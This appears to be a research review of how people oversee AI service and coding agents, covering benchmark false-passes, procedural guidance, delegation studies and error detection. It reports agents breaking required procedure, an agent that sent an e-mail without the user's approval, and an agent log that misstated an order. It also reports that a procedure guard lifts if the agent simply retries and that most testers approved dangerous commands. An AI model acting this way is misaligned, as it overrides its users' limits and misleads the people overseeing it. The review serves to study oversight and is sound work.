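DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks above GPT-5.4 on results alone, but below it when procedure is also checked. With 120 runs per model, many of the differences between models could be due to chance, and only six of the 21 comparisons were statistically significant. The gap between results and procedure is much clearer. In banking, agents reached the right result in 132 of 140 runs, but also followed the procedure in only eight of those.

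The judge model makes mistakes, but they don't explain the gap. A software engineer reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini, and the judge's verdict matched the engineer's on 106 of them. Going by the published error rates, the judge passed ten of the 93 runs the engineer failed and failed four of the 27 the engineer passed. It was therefore slightly too lenient, which would make false-passes look rarer than they were. The researchers had also used these runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. When they replaced the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 runs, the share passing both checks rose only from 13.9 to 14.7 per cent.

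The age of the agents matters more. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, seven months before the study. The researchers used newer models as judges than as agents, and tested none from Anthropic or Google. The agents had policy instructions but not the full list of grading criteria, which may explain some of their failures. The best agents available now may well do better, but nobody has published results for them on this test.

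Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of carrying out the final action. Normally the agent only prepares a draft, such as a dispute form, and ordinary software submits it once the simulated customer confirms the details. When the agent submitted the form itself, the share of GPT-5.4 runs with both the right result and the right procedure fell from 20.8 to 0.8 per cent.

This comparison overstates the case for keeping the final step away from the agent, because the grading rules forbade agents to submit anything, and an agent allowed to submit lost marks for doing so. When the researchers rescored the same runs without the checks on submission, the figure rose to 18.3 per cent. The remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance. Having software submit the draft guarantees that the customer has confirmed it, but doesn't make the agent give the customer the required notices beforehand.

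### Where the tests go wrong

Somebody has to decide what the policy means before an agent can be scored against it. The policy in the kettle example doesn't specify whether the £50 refund limit applies to each payment or each order. An agent that refunds £30 twice for the same kettle breaks the rule only if the limit applies to each order. Until the shop decides which it is, nobody can tell whether a supervisor who lets both refunds stand is relying too much on the agent.

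CXBench's design required many choices of this kind. Regulation E requires the bank to give its notice when the customer reports the problem. CXBench checks that the notice comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft, although the regulation sets no such deadline. In the insurance tasks, the agent must read the policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. That order comes from company procedure, not the cited regulations. A false-pass therefore breaks a rule of the test but may not break the law.

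An earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong expected results or unclear instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents scored considerably higher on these sound tasks. Their confidence also looked better calibrated, since an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Separately, in December 2025 the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

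τ³-bench corrected many of the known errors, but its airline tasks still leave much of the policy untested. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had two language models look for tasks in which the customer's request conflicts with a policy rule. Depending on the model, only 31 or 46 per cent of the rules came up in at least three such tasks. These are a model's judgments, which agreed only moderately to strongly with a human reviewer's in a separate check. Still, a high score on this test could hide weaknesses on rules that it hardly touches.

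Another weakness of tests with simulated customers is that the results can depend on which model plays the customer. Chen and colleagues ran the same agent, based on Gemini 3.5, on the same 114 retail tasks with two different customer models. The agent passed 67 tasks with Gemini 2.5 as the customer and 89 with Gemini 3.5, where passing meant succeeding in at least three of four runs. This difference of 19 percentage points is larger than many of the improvements that researchers report for agents.

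Simulated customers can also make mistakes that look like the agent's. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that some simulated customers made up details that weren't in their instructions, and others ended the conversation before the agent had finished.

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried to complete 18 τ-bench retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

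With American participants, the agent completed 31 per cent of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39 per cent of those it had completed in 60 per cent of simulated runs. Some of this mismatch is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using five simulated runs of each. But success also differed between groups of people, which a single simulated customer can't show. The agent succeeded in 51 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over. A shop that relies on simulated tests could therefore overestimate how well its agent serves some of its customers.

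### Checking the whole procedure

Guiding an agent through the policy step by step can reduce procedural errors. Balaji and colleagues at Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company, tested this with the JourneyBench benchmark. It represents each procedure as a chart of steps and branches, such as the checks a lender makes before approving a loan. A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly.

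One study compared agents that received the whole procedure at once with agents that received only the current step and its tools. In the step-by-step version, ordinary software chose the next step based on the result of the last one. The step-by-step version raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.564 to 0.717. It also brought the smaller GPT-4o mini to 0.649, higher than GPT-4o scored when given the whole procedure.

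When the customer supplied everything needed and all the tools worked, GPT-4o scored almost the same with the guidance (0.873) as without it (0.871). The guidance helped when something went wrong. When a tool failed, for example, the score rose from 0.511 to 0.857, because the guided agent stopped where the unguided one often carried on. All the models tested date from 2024, so newer ones may need less help. The score covers only tool calls, so an agent would not lose points for failing to give a notice in conversation.

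In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used a second language model to track the agent's progress through the procedure. They first had a model turn the written policy into a chart of steps, each with a condition for completing it. Every time the customer writes, the second model checks the conversation and tool results for the first step the agent has not completed, then gives the agent its next instruction. A customer's statement can establish what they want or agree to, but a tool must confirm facts such as eligibility.

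The system also blocks the agent's first attempt to change a record before the required steps are complete. The block then lifts until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately tries again can make the change.

The researchers tested this on τ²-bench with GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the second model. Average pass^4 rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The airline score rose from 0.46 to 0.62, while the small gain in retail could have been chance. Telecom policy contains many rules about the order of steps, and much of the work is instructing the customer. A guard that checked only the agent's changes to records barely helped there, with a pass^4 of 0.20.

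The chart without the second model did not help the agent complete more of the tasks that required a change. The agent apparently needs something else to keep track of its place in the chart.

The telecom gain may not carry over to better agents. Without guidance, GPT-5.4 passed 38 per cent of telecom runs in this study, while the best models on Artificial Analysis' telecom leaderboard score 99 per cent. The two set-ups differ, but an agent that already scores near 99 per cent has little room to improve. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with a higher pass^4, 0.72, and rose only to 0.78, no better than with the simpler guard.

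Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent followed procedure in 160 telecom runs. Their percentages imply that the unguided agent reached the right result in 79 runs, of which 28 met every procedural check. With guidance, 142 runs reached the right result and 90 met every check. The number of false-passes, meaning runs that reached the right result but failed a check, barely changed, from 51 without guidance to 52 with it. Guidance turned many outright failures into right results, but some of those runs still broke a rule.

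Guidance adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation. The chart can also contain restrictions that aren't in the policy, or repeat the policy's mistakes, so someone who knows the policy has to review the chart before the system goes into use.

### Reconsidering hard cases

Many requests are simple, so Chen and colleagues had the agent reconsider only in complex conversations. After each customer message, a short call to the agent's own model labels the conversation simple or complex. A conversation might be complex because the customer wants several things, or because they want an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. Once a conversation is labeled complex, it keeps that label.

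In complex cases, the agent can tell the customer about a conflict before it acts. Before each change to the records, the model also reviews the proposed action to check that it affects the right order, respects what the customer said earlier, and would not block something the customer wants later. It can then go ahead, correct the action, ask the customer or stop.

The researchers found conflicts of this kind in 61 of the 114 τ²-bench retail tasks. The new method improved results on these tasks in all three combinations of agent and simulated customer. The Gemini 3.5 agent went from 37 to 45 tasks passed with one customer model and from 41 to 45 with the other. The ChatGPT 5.5 agent went from 48 to 53.

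Across all 114 tasks, however, the ChatGPT 5.5 agent's score fell from 96 to 89. Subtracting the tasks with conflicts shows a drop from 48 to 36 on the 53 routine ones. Chen and colleagues say that routine requests can dilute the method's benefit, but dilution would not turn a gain into a loss. They also report that only tasks with conflicts reached the stricter workflow, which leaves the loss unexplained. If a score can drop by twelve tasks for unknown reasons, gains of four to eight tasks are weak evidence that reconsidering helps.

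### What the outcome hides

Suppose a supervisor reviewed all 840 CXBench runs by checking only the final records, and made no mistakes in judging them. The supervisor would reject the 258 runs with the wrong result and accept the other 582. But 466 of the accepted runs broke the procedure. Of the 724 runs that had the wrong result or broke the procedure, the supervisor would therefore have accepted 64 per cent, which is the overreliance rate.

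The same supervisor would also misjudge the agents' accuracy. In banking, they would estimate it at 94 per cent, when only 6 per cent of runs were right in both result and procedure. Some false passes do more harm than others, and a bank might care less about a missed notice than about a dispute filed for the wrong payment. But it can't judge the harm from missed notices without knowing how often agents miss them.

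Software can find some of these errors without anyone reading a conversation. CXBench's fixed rules, which check, for example, the order of steps, caught 137 of the 466 false-passes. The judge model found the other 329 only by reading the traces, and a supervisor would have to read them too to find those errors.

A run of good outcomes can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. If an agent handles a certain kind of refund correctly 80 per cent of the time, there is about a one in three chance that the first five a supervisor sees will all be right.

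## What leads people to hand a task to an agent?

In 2021 Baird and Maruping argued that "using" no longer describes how people relate to software that can take on a task and work out how to do it. They proposed treating the relationship as delegation, in which one party transfers rights and responsibilities for a task to another. The transfer can go in either direction. For example, a supervisor delegates a refund to an agent, and the agent delegates it back by escalating a case it isn't allowed to settle. Before delegating, a person has to judge what the other party can do and how that compares with doing the task alone.

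People may be bad at deciding what to hand to an AI because they misjudge their own ability. In an experiment that Fügener and colleagues published in 2022, people and an AI system classified images, and the AI was better at it. The two together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which images to pass to people, but not when people chose which images to pass to the AI. People chose poorly which images to keep because they misjudged how well they could classify them, and they didn't seem to be avoiding the AI.

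### Confidence in the agent and in oneself

In their experiment with a scripted AI, Biswas and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right and how confident they were of doing the task themselves. Both ratings predicted whether participants let the AI answer the next question. Estimates from an analysis of both ratings together imply that 10 extra points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21 per cent, while 10 extra points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14 per cent.

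Some of that belief came from the participants' general attitudes. Before seeing any of the AI's answers on a task, participants expected it to be about 8 points more accurate for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of trust in automation. People who knew more about AI also began with slightly higher expectations. Two supervisors given the same agent may therefore start by delegating different amounts of work to it.

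In the experiment described earlier, experience with one task also affected expectations about the next. Once the researchers knew how accurate a participant believed the AI had been on the previous task, its actual accuracy did not help them predict that participant's expectation for the next one. Suppose one supervisor finishes a month of address changes thinking the agent is 95 per cent accurate, and another finishes thinking it is 75 per cent accurate. Based on the experiment's two estimates of the carry-over, the first would start refunds with an expectation 6 to 9 points higher. If the second supervisor would delegate 50 refunds in 100, the first would delegate about 53 or 54. That difference is too small to explain by itself why somebody hands over a whole category of work.

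Participants in this experiment could always answer the question themselves. People who can't do the work have less choice, and may delegate to an agent they distrust. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 20 professionals built a data analysis with a coding agent. The participant least comfortable with delegating was a designer with little experience of data science. The designer had the agent build the analysis anyway, explaining, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The result covered 63 per cent of what the task required, and the designer rated their confidence in it at one out of five.

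Two data scientists in the same study delegated very differently, although the researchers classed both as experts who trusted AI. One usually read only the agent's summaries at work but was more hands-on in the study because the data were unfamiliar. The other gave the job to three sub-agents, as usual, and ran out of time before reviewing their output. With 20 participants, this is only suggestive, but trust alone would not have predicted the designer's behaviour or the difference between the data scientists.

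### An e-mail sent without asking

A person may also want an agent to ask before it acts, however good its work is. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied this in *Assistant or Actor?* with 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. The students spent 25 to 30 minutes working with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. None of them had used it before. They all worked through the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test e-mail account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

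| Task, in order | Stakes, as labelled by the researchers | Success | Trust | Wish for approval | Need to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an e-mail to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
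| Pick the right file to submit as an assignment | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Students wanted the agent to ask before acting ("wish for approval") significantly more for the e-mail than for any other task. Trust was significantly lower for the e-mail than for every other task except the schedule. The differences in how much students wanted to check the result could easily be due to chance.

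This version of OpenClaw sent the e-mail without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the message but still thought it should have paused for review, in case there was something to add or leave out. Eight students had a milder complaint of the same kind about the schedule, where the agent surprised them by saving a file they hadn't asked for.

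Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a person accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without asking. It differs from overreliance because the work may be good, so making the agent more accurate would not remove the regret. For example, an agent could send a customer the correct refund, within policy, and the supervisor might still wish it had asked first, perhaps because the customer had complained twice before and the supervisor wanted to phone.

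The students' regret may have been separate from quality, but the evidence for this is limited. The e-mail had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the lost trust may have been about the writing. The students were also responding to a question that asked for something confusing or risky, and a missing confirmation step was an obvious answer. Those who wanted the agent to ask next time did not necessarily regret that it had acted. No student ruled out using the tool, although nine of the 20 would have limited it to low-risk personal tasks.

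### Why the e-mail and not the assignment?

Students wanted approval least for the assignment, even though it had the most at stake. Submitting the wrong version could cost them a grade. This suggests that stakes weren't their main concern. The likely reason is that the agent only named a file, which the student could open and check before deciding whether to submit it, so the student could still catch a mistake before it did any harm. High stakes were a reason to check the agent's answer, as several students wrote they would, but not to stop the agent from giving one.

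That chance had passed by the time the student saw the e-mail, which had also gone to somebody else under the student's name. A person can quietly fix a mistake in a private file, but correcting an e-mail takes a second e-mail, which draws attention to the first. That may be why visibility to outsiders matters as well as irreversibility.

In service work, an agent's action is often both visible outside the firm and impossible to undo, as when it e-mails a customer to promise a refund. Other actions have only one of these properties. If the agent permanently deletes an internal note, nobody outside the firm notices. If it books a customer on the wrong flight, the customer sees the mistake, but the airline may be able to reverse it free of charge. It is unclear from the study's explanation which of these a supervisor would mind more.

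The five tasks can't show what caused the reaction, because the e-mail differed from the assignment in too many ways at once. It was irreversible, another person would see it, it was a social message, and it was the only task that ended with the agent contacting somebody. The researchers label both tasks "irreversible" in their task table, but the agent never submitted the assignment, so the comparison was closer to one between acting and advising. They acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause, and conclude only that high stakes alone don't produce the reaction they saw. Separating the causes would require actions with equal stakes that vary in whether other people see them and whether they can be undone.

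Even the narrower conclusion depends on the students treating an imaginary assignment as a high-stakes one, though no grade was at risk. Pochampally and colleagues argue that real consequences would make people object more strongly to the unapproved e-mail, which seems right, but they might also make people much warier about the assignment. The fixed order of the tasks is also a problem. The e-mail came second and was the first time the students saw the agent act in the outside world, so the later tasks may have seemed harmless by comparison. An agent that showed a draft before sending might not have provoked the reaction at all.

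### What people say they would hand over

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues covers far more tasks, but the delegation was hypothetical. Between April and July 2026, 289 respondents, all with some experience of AI, considered tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, health and work. For each area, respondents saw one task chosen at random from five. They then said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it. Overall, 41 per cent of answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount", and 16 per cent were "none".

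Respondents rated how much of a task they wanted to hand over, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Average ratings ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel. Work was in the lower half, at 1.96. Respondents wanted to hand over the whole task in 25 per cent of answers about communication, but only 11 per cent of answers about work.

The survey's communication tasks were mostly preparation, such as drafting messages, translating and summarising conversations, which may explain why the enthusiasm for them contrasts with the students' reaction to the e-mail. When an agent drafts a message, the person still decides whether to send it. Scheduling appointments was an exception because it involved commitments to others, and one respondent wanted the agent to find a time but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

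Trust was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted to hand over. With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale was associated with a 0.47-point increase in how much of the task respondents wanted it to do. Having used AI for the task before added 0.16 points, and expecting to save money added a little. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to hand over slightly less. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference after accounting for the other factors.

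How much a task affected respondents' own long-term well-being, or that of people they cared about, also made no measurable difference to their wish to delegate it. This seems to agree with the student study's finding that stakes matter less than one would expect. But the analysis held trust constant, so if people trust an agent less with important tasks, part of the effect of stakes would show up as an effect of trust. Respondents also rated their trust and wish to delegate in the same sitting, and some may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

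When respondents described in their own words how the AI should do a task, 66 per cent of the usable answers asked it to help or work alongside them, 48 per cent asked it to carry out the task, and 26 per cent asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues call the common wish for an agent that does much of the work under human control "bounded autonomy". But only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. The question didn't ask about oversight, so leaving it out doesn't show that people were willing to give it up. Still, the answers contrast sharply with those of the students. Many people may not think to ask for an approval step until an agent has acted without one.

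Neither study provides much direct evidence about service desks. The survey's five work tasks were expense claims, job applications, hiring, monitoring computer security and writing HR messages. It also included a customer service task, but the respondent was the customer.

### Experienced users hand over more

Stated preferences can change once people use an agent every day. The best data on this come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission for each action by default, but users can set it to approve every action automatically. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

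More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic takes the two increases together as a sign that people change how they supervise as they learn. On this reading, people learn from experience when the agent needs watching, which would bring their reliance on it closer to its actual reliability.

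The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports less favourably on the same figures, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even at an interruption rate of 9 per cent, 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. Turning off the prompts would also raise the rate somewhat by itself, because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt to stop it. If the interruption rate leaves out those refusals, as Anthropic's description suggests, experienced users could be stopping the agent less often overall.

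People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had enough to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. The company notes that experienced users may take on harder work, which would need more input from them.

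People may also switch off the approval prompts because clicking "allow" many times a day is tedious and nothing has gone badly wrong yet, without having learned much about where the agent fails. Auto-approval would then rise whether or not the agent was reliable enough to justify it.

Self-selection could produce the same curve without anyone changing their behavior. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

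The explanations imply different patterns. If people learn where the agent is reliable, they should require fewer approvals mainly for the kinds of work it does well, and require more again after it makes mistakes. If they drift into relying on it, approvals should fall at a similar rate for all kinds of work. If the heavy users were always different, those who later reached 750 sessions should already have used auto-approval more in their first 50. Anthropic could check this by following the same users over time, but the published curves compare users at different levels of experience. To show that the extra reliance was justified, someone would also have to judge whether the work users let through was correct.

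One result from inside the company fits the learning account somewhat better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People stepped in less as the agent improved, as they would if their reliance were calibrated. But these people work for the agent's maker, and the average would also have fallen if they had merely become less careful.

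Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined a different kind of experience, people's understanding of the task itself, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the significant decisions in each transcript and classified them by who had made them. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The model also rated each user's expertise in the task. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's to about twelve.

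This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that experts more often steered the agent closely while novices left decisions to it. But the two studies counted different things. An expert can set off a long series of actions with a precise instruction and still keep the important choices, while a novice may hand over those choices by giving a vague request. So the number of actions an agent takes without interruption is a poor measure of how much judgment someone has delegated.

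The gap in actions between novices and experts also shrinks when similar sessions are compared. Each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9 per cent more actions among sessions in the same month with similar kinds and values of work, similar occupations and the same family of models. That compounds to about 41 per cent more actions from novice to expert, whereas in the raw figures the number more than doubles. The model's expertise ratings also depended partly on how precisely people gave directions, and precise directions might themselves lead the agent to do more.

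Experts succeeded more often. After similar adjustments, 15 per cent of sessions rated novice ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of those rated intermediate or above. People who know the task may therefore be partly justified in letting the agent run longer. This supports learned calibration better than the auto-approval curve does, though the data don't show whether individual experts delegated more on tasks where the agent was more reliable.

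Programmers can run code to see whether it works before they release it, but a supervisor checking a refund may have to compare the policy, the order and what the customer said. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to take a different form, where checking work needs as much expertise as doing it.

### When the employer decides

The people in these studies were students, survey respondents, online participants, programmers and staff at a technology company. None was supervising an agent at a service desk. Most could decide how much to hand over, but a service employee often can't, because management decides which tickets go to the agent.

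The best evidence on this kind of mandated delegation is the 17-day Taobao trial by Wang and colleagues. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The company's system decided which chats were standard enough for the agent. Supervisors couldn't decline to delegate a chat at the start, but they remained responsible for seeing the agent's chats through to the end.

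The agent shortened chats and made little difference to how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers rated the chats that were eligible for the agent substantially lower. The supervisors paid more attention to the chats they still handled themselves, switching away from them less often and for less time. Across both kinds of chat, service became faster with no material change in quality.

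The supervisors had no say in the initial delegation, but they could decide which chats to watch. A supervisor who turned to another customer let the agent's work stand, at least until the monitoring software raised an alarm. The way they were paid may have encouraged this. For chats they handled themselves, workers earned an amount per chat multiplied by a quality bonus. For chats eligible for the agent, the researchers describe payment by volume, whether the worker or the agent did the work, and mention no quality bonus. If there was none, workers who cared about earnings had a good reason to watch the agent less, regardless of how much they trusted it.

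Nobody in the trial could choose whether to work with the agent, so the results don't show whether choice would have led to better supervision. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier Taobao trial with the same limitation, in which Alibaba randomly gave some of 5,940 newer employees access to an AI assistant for four weeks. In both trials the company extended the system to everyone the day after the experiment ended, so there was no later group of volunteers to compare with.

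Other research suggests that choice affects how people feel about delegation. Pochampally and colleagues cite Adam and colleagues (2024), who found that people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, and sometimes resisted when the system started it. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, which found that for nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. An employer that follows the experts will therefore often impose more delegation than its staff would choose. Neither finding shows whether those employees would check the agent's work more carefully or just resent having to delegate.

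The Taobao result may also be partly due to the workers being remote gig workers, who could shift spare attention to better-paid chats. Employees on a fixed salary might instead use the time to watch the agent more closely, or their managers might give them more tickets.

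## How well do people notice an agent's mistakes?

The Taobao supervisors who turned to their own customers could not see what the agent was doing meanwhile. But people can also miss mistakes in agent work that they are looking at. In several experiments, many participants accepted a mistake that was on their screen.

Researchers who studied pilots and control-room operators described two tendencies that lead people to miss an automated system's mistakes. Complacency means checking the system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias means giving its output more weight than other evidence, so that a person follows a wrong recommendation or overlooks a problem because no alarm went off. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), draw on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey to describe complacency as a decision about attention. People with several things to do shift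 attention away from a system they assume is working, more so when they are busy, even if they don't trust it especially highly. Doing so is a problem only when they check less than the system's errors justify.

### Flaws in a plausible plan

In He and colleagues' experiment with a simulated personal assistant, three of the six plans were flawed, so the results show how often people notice a mistake before the agent carries it out. The participants worked in four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

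| Task | Flaw in the plan | Judged the plan correctly (range across groups) | Right result when nobody could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Both trades in one step, although the agent took only one action per step | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | A last step that none of the agent's tools could carry out | 3–10% | 44% |

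People mostly trusted whatever plan they saw, so between 75 and 97 per cent of each group judged the sound plans correctly.

The low figures look somewhat worse than they are because the researchers counted any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake. But the agent paid the credit card bill correctly in 78 per cent of the runs without human involvement, so it was reasonable to trust that plan.

The currency task is better evidence. Unless somebody edited the plan, the agent could make only one of the two trades, yet 80 to 89 per cent of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. They would not have known the one-action rule from everyday life, because it belonged to the study's own plan format, but the tutorial covered it. The outcome was easier to judge, because the agent had bought the euros but never sold the dollars, yet 52 to 56 per cent of the same people trusted it.

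In each group, participants judged about half the plans and two-thirds of the results correctly, whether or not they could edit plans or approve actions. Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and approving actions took more effort. Participants with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging the results.

Some people also spoiled sound plans by editing them. The agent set a series of alarms correctly for 89 to 95 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan, but for only 75 to 82 per cent of those who could. Having people approve the agent's actions helped with a trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary. Approval raised the share of correct trips from at most 6 per cent to about 22 per cent, so most people who had a chance to correct the choice still ended up with the wrong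 trip.

Newer agents would make fewer of these mistakes. But their plans would presumably look at least as plausible as those of older agents, so the remaining mistakes might be no easier to spot.

### Small errors in a long record

A supervisor can usually see more than the agent's plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find errors when they can read the whole trace. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. Magentic-UI displays the agent's plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

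In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used the system for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching.

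The other tasks went better. Five of ten attempts to collect a list of tuna recipes were wrong, as was one of nine attempts to order a pizza. The failed pizza order is the closest to service work. The participant had added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

Some people noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. People can accept such problems in their own tasks, but a supervisor can't overlook a skipped identity check if company policy requires one.

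### Why a reasonable process misleads

The researchers then tried three ways of shortening the trace. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People recognized wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People also spent longer with the checklist, about nine minutes per answer compared with seven for the flowchart.

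People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps often were logical, but a summary of them would be the same whether the agent had read the right price or made one up. For the aquarium task, it might list finding the ticket prices, multiplying them by four visits and comparing the total with the price of the passes.

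A process that looks reasonable is evidence of a right answer only if right answers come from such processes more often than wrong answers do. Suppose an agent is right in 90 per cent of cases, and its process looks reasonable 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a supervisor who sees a reasonable process should raise their estimate that the answer is right from 90 per cent to about 90.5 per cent. A supervisor who feels reassured by the process will usually raise their estimate much further.

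Omissions are especially hard to see this way. Participants often checked the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, but they had no easy way to tell whether the agent had overlooked a better source. One complained of being able to check only "certain facts", not whether the search was complete.

The kettle case has the same difficulty. The trace might list an identity check, the right order, a £60 refund and a polite e-mail, all correct. The mistake is that it has no line for the manager's approval, and the supervisor will notice this only if they remember the £50 limit and look for the approval.

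### Faster checking, with more confidence in wrong answers

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

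The published averages imply the following counts.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

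People found each error about 40 seconds faster with the redesigned trace, but they didn't find more errors. The overreliance rate was 46 per cent with both versions. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

More worryingly, the redesigned trace removed a difference in confidence between people who accepted a wrong answer and people who accepted a right one. With the ordinary trace, those who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure of themselves. A firm could have used that doubt, for instance by asking a colleague to look at any case the supervisor felt unsure about. In a study by He and colleagues, confidence moved in the opposite direction, falling when people took part in planning or execution.

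The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. For some rules, a shop could avoid this by having ordinary software check the records. For example, the tick for a manager's approval would appear only if the software found the approval.

With 12 participants, these results are very uncertain. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence about wrong answers was only just statistically significant. The participants also had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Many redid the task themselves, which a supervisor with forty tickets waiting would not have time to do.

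### Approving one more prompt

People have much less time and much less to read when an agent asks them to approve a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

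Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automatic check that Anthropic was introducing to replace most of these prompts blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

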